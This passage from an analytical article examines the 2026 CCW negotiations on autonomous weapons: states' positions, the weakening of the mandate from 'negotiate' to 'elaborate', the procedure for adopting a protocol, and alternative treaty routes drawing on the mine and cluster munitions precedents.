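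States did not divide over endorsement in the usual way. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, which met a week after the adoption, Russia and India wanted the conference to endorse the elements, and so did Norway. Panama and Mexico, which both wanted a treaty, spoke only of taking note of the text. Both regretted the group's deletions and may not have wanted to give extra weight to a version they considered incomplete.

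### Negotiations or more expert work

Austria told the committee that only work towards a concrete result, not another mandate to deliberate, would solve the issues left over from the last week. It wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements. South Africa also asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland sought a legally binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. Brazil, New Zealand, Mexico, Ireland, Colombia, Cuba and the Philippines wanted negotiations too.

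The ICRC's delegate made the same point, saying that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping if it was only going to repeat itself. If the parties did renew a similar mandate, Panama wanted the group to meet for no more than five days.

France said that the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but it was ready to work on any version that everyone could accept.

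India wanted the group to have enough time to continue its deliberations, and to become a place where governments compare how they apply the elements at home. Russia supported a new mandate under which the group would "remain a forum for discussions". The United States asked for several years of work, with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. Its delegate spoke of work needed "to develop an instrument", so the American position was less closed to one than Russia's.

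Singapore argued for waiting. Its delegate accepted that many states regard a legally binding instrument as the gold standard, but said a premature one would not meet that standard. It could hardly be effective, the delegate argued, if the states most able to develop and operate these weapons stayed out.

A negotiation and an expert discussion might proceed in much the same way. Norway suggested that negotiators could hold separate meetings with technical experts, as the CCW's parties had done in the early 2000s when they negotiated on explosive remnants of war. The American subgroups could have done similar work. The main difference is that negotiators with a deadline have to produce a text or admit that they failed, and other governments can see who prevented agreement, whereas a discussion group can report a useful exchange of views and ask for another year.

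### Seventy-six states

By the end of the September session, 76 states had expressed support for moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch published these figures and credited them to Stop Killer Robots, whose August briefing had counted 66 parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Automated Decision Research keeps a running tally in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which builds on the 42-state statement of September 2025.

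The figures come from campaigners, but governments support the main conclusion. Ireland told the preparatory committee that during the final session a majority of the parties had called for negotiations, through one statement by Brazil for 47 states and another by Algeria for the African parties.

Seventy of the 128 parties, about 55 per cent, were ready to negotiate, but they did not necessarily want the same result. The 2025 statement referred only to "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Under the consensus rule, the support of a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

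### The proposals before the conference

Seven states put forward the most ambitious plan: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 and wanted a draft protocol ready for the parties' annual meeting that year. The negotiators would build on the September elements, but the proposal did not list specific prohibitions.

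On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons, circulated a slower version. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Schialer suggested 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. The expert group had also needed 30 days to agree on its elements. Schialer's plan kept the two words that mattered most to treaty supporters, "negotiate" and "protocol".

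The United States and Russia wanted neither. According to Løvold, both had earlier said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. At the conference itself, the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to a report by the US broadcaster NPR cited in Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, took a different view and on 29 October adopted a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. According to Løvold, the vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

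First Committee resolutions go to the full Assembly, which normally votes on them in December, and do not bind the CCW. The committee's 163 votes overstate support for a binding treaty, because the resolution, like the statement of the 42, refers only to "an instrument". The result does show that very few governments were willing to publicly vote against negotiations.

### Monday's dispute over observers

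The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. The European Union is an observer at CCW meetings because only states can join the convention, and observers have long been allowed to speak. The day before the conference opened, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge this practice, mainly because of the EU.

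Russia did so and blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes that first day's disruption. A conference cannot formally begin its work without an agenda, so the parties continued in informal meetings. According to Politico, as relayed by Stanciuc, Russia kept the observers out.

The annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and delegates skipped the general debate. The parties had time to set the dates for 2026, but a meeting that short would not have been enough to agree on a mandate they had disputed for months.

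The informal format allowed the talks to continue. But as in September, delegates settled the wording in private, so outsiders have to rely on what participants told journalists.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the mandate changed. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law on these weapons, and he plainly regards the outcome as a defeat. His main facts match the news agencies' reports.

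Early in the week, a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year, but the wording then weakened in stages.

| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
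| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

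The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols, and nobody seemed to know what a second framework inside it would do. The Friday text said that the protocol would "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop further rules only "where appropriate".

By two in the morning, treaty supporters had given up any promise of a binding result, but Russia still objected to two expressions. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

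Russia was the most visible opponent of binding rules, but not the only one. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted them. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument". A government that did not want a protocol could therefore let Russia block it and keep its own objections fairly quiet.

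A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared going home with nothing. Their fear was reasonable, since the group's mandate had run out and without a decision it would have had no authority to meet in 2027. The chair of the talks announced the agreement at about half past four on Saturday morning.

### The new mandate

Under the decision, the group of experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report back in 2028. Politico, as relayed by Stanciuc, reports that the instrument will fall under international humanitarian law and that the decision does not mention a legally binding one. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the conference left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

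Neither Løvold's account nor ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, mentions an endorsement of the September elements or how many days the group will meet. The group can work from its own text without an endorsement, but an endorsement, or a sentence making the elements the basis of the work, would make it harder for a delegation to reopen the definition or other paragraphs that took years to settle.

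The mandate compares better with earlier mandates than with Schialer's draft. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots called that mandate ambiguous and said it fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. Under the 2023 mandate, the group had to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), whereas it now has to write the instrument itself.

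"Elaborate" is also a stronger verb than Russia's insistence on it suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. But unlike the mandate on autonomous weapons, the cybercrime mandate named a convention as the goal.

The word "instrument" in the new mandate allows for a treaty but does not commit any government to one. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the group could now fulfil its mandate with a document that contains neither.

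News organisations framed the decision differently. Geo News' headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), emphasised the aim of regulation, while ABC News' headline stressed the lack of a firm commitment. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, said the parties had merely put the problem off for two more years.

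The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be a politically binding agreement or a legally binding protocol. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI gives these two as examples of possible new regulation. A state that opposes binding rules has at least two chances to stop them. It can object to a provision while the group drafts the text, and in 2028 it can object to making the finished text a protocol.

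### How a protocol is made

The convention itself sets out the procedure, mainly in Articles 4, 5 and 8.

1. **Proposal.** Any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. It sends the proposal to the UN secretary-general, who keeps the convention's official records and asks the other parties whether they want a conference. If a majority agrees, and the majority includes at least 18 states, he must convene one. Review Conferences can also consider new protocols, so states that have prepared a draft in an expert group do not need this step.
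2. **Adoption.** The conference agrees on the text. All states may take part fully, including those that have not joined the CCW. Under Article 8, a new protocol is adopted "in the same manner as this Convention". Governments adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, and the parties have treated consensus as the rule ever since.
3. **Consent.** Each government decides whether to accept the protocol, usually after its parliament has approved it. It then notifies the secretary-general. A party to the CCW can decline a new protocol and remain a party.
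4. **Entry into force.** The protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has given its consent. For a state that consents later, it takes effect six months after that state's own notification.

A state that allows a protocol to be adopted by not objecting has not yet promised to obey it. Russia could do this in 2028 and never join. It still has a reason to resist negotiations, because an adopted protocol would put pressure on states outside it, and courts and other governments could cite it as evidence of what the law requires.

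The last two protocols took effect about three years after the parties adopted them. The protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in October 1995, took effect in July 1998, and the one on explosive remnants of war, adopted in November 2003, took effect in November 2006. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and governments accepted it at a similar speed, it would bind its first members in the second half of 2031.

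Suppose that Germany and Brazil had joined by then and Russia had not. The protocol would govern how the German and Brazilian armies used autonomous weapons against each other, but a war between them is unlikely. In a coalition war against a state outside the protocol, members would remain bound towards one another, but the convention would extend the protocol's rules to that state only if it accepted and applied them. General humanitarian law would still bind all sides.

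The proposal stage deserves more attention than it received in November, because it does not require consensus. A majority of the CCW's 128 parties is 65, so if the 70 parties that supported negotiations all asked for a conference, the secretary-general would have to convene it even if Russia objected. Panama suggested to the preparatory committee that the parties explore Article 8, which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had listed as an option in a joint working paper.

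This route would give treaty supporters a conference but probably would not produce a protocol. Russia would attend, and so could states outside the CCW, and any of them could object when the conference came to adopt the text. Supporters could argue that the convention never uses the word "consensus" and that the conference may write its own voting rules. Several of the 70 would probably not want that fight, since they value the CCW for having procedures that the military powers accept. The route is more useful for presenting a complete draft and making opponents reject it openly.

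### A treaty through the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can stop it. It could open negotiations itself and adopt the result by majority.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers the export of conventional arms, is the best precedent. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished text at a UN conference. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later with only those three states voting against. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

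The 163 states that voted for the October resolution would be enough for the Assembly to do this for autonomous weapons. But they were asking the CCW to negotiate, and some of them would oppose a move to New York. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned the preparatory committee that transferring the subject to another forum would deepen divisions. The Assembly has moved carefully so far. It held two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025 and continued to support the work in Geneva.

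The Arms Trade Treaty also had support that a treaty on autonomous weapons lacks. Most of the large arms exporters, including the United States, helped write it and voted for it, though the United States later decided not to ratify it. The nearer parallel may be the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated under an Assembly mandate. It passed with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

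### A separate treaty

Governments that want rules can also meet on their own, without the UN. They have done this twice after the CCW disappointed them.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited any government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a treaty, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

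Cluster munitions are a closer parallel. They scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until somebody steps on them. In November 2006 the Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate on them, and Norway announced that it would start its own process. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin.

The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty. Supporters of this route say the treaties worked anyway, at least in part. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and many armies outside the treaty used them far less than before. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, ended production in 2016, partly because of the political climate around the weapon. A treaty can make a weapon embarrassing to buy and hard to finance, even in countries that have not joined.

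The war in Ukraine shows that this effect is limited when a country feels threatened. Russia has used both weapons on a large scale, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. Five members of the mine treaty that border Russia or Belarus (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) left it in the winter of 2025 to 2026. A government facing large numbers of cheap autonomous drones might also put its own defence before treaty limits on such weapons.

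### Leaving the military powers out

The first argument for leaving them out is that time is short. The ICRC warned before the conference that the risks will be much harder to contain once armies have deployed these weapons widely. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a large scale. If that is right, states have limited time to write rules before armies depend on the weapons. The CCW has just spent ten years on a set of elements and has allowed two more for an instrument.

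A treaty among willing states could also be much stricter, because delegations would not have to find wording that Russia can accept. It could restore what the group deleted in September, such as the limit on weapons that change their own instructions, and include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

Singapore's objection remains serious, though. The CCW includes nearly all the states that build advanced weapons, as India and Japan both stressed, and a strict treaty among states without such weapons would restrain very few of the weapons themselves. Some members would also be allied with powers outside the treaty, and would have to work out whether their soldiers could fight beside an American unit that uses a banned system. Members of the cluster munitions treaty already face the same question.

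Compliance would also be harder to verify than under either of the earlier treaties. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them, but the only difference between a drone that needs an operator's approval for each target and one that doesn't may be software, which an army could change overnight. States outside the treaty would attract less criticism if nobody could tell which kind of drone they were using. A CCW protocol would have the same weakness, but its members could at least ask the major powers about their practice at regular meetings.

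The better route therefore depends on what the rules contain. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is simple enough for the public to understand, and a manufacturer could be ashamed of breaking it. Such a ban can work without the military powers, as the mine ban did for many years. But detailed standards for legal review, testing and the choice of search areas matter mainly to the armies that build and use advanced systems, so a treaty setting such standards would achieve little without those armies.

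Governments do not have to choose between the two immediately. The United States had been resisting negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW when Norway began its own process. In June 2007, four months after that process first met in Oslo, the United States announced that it would support negotiations in the CCW. A credible alternative in 2027 might persuade some of the governments that are content to let Russia's opposition conceal their own to be more flexible in Geneva.

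But a treaty made outside the CCW can also make a later CCW protocol harder to agree on. By 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India were willing to accept a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states refused, most of them because they had already accepted a complete ban and did not want a weaker text to legitimize newer cluster munitions. The Fourth Review Conference ended without a protocol, so the largest owners of cluster munitions accepted no new limits on them.
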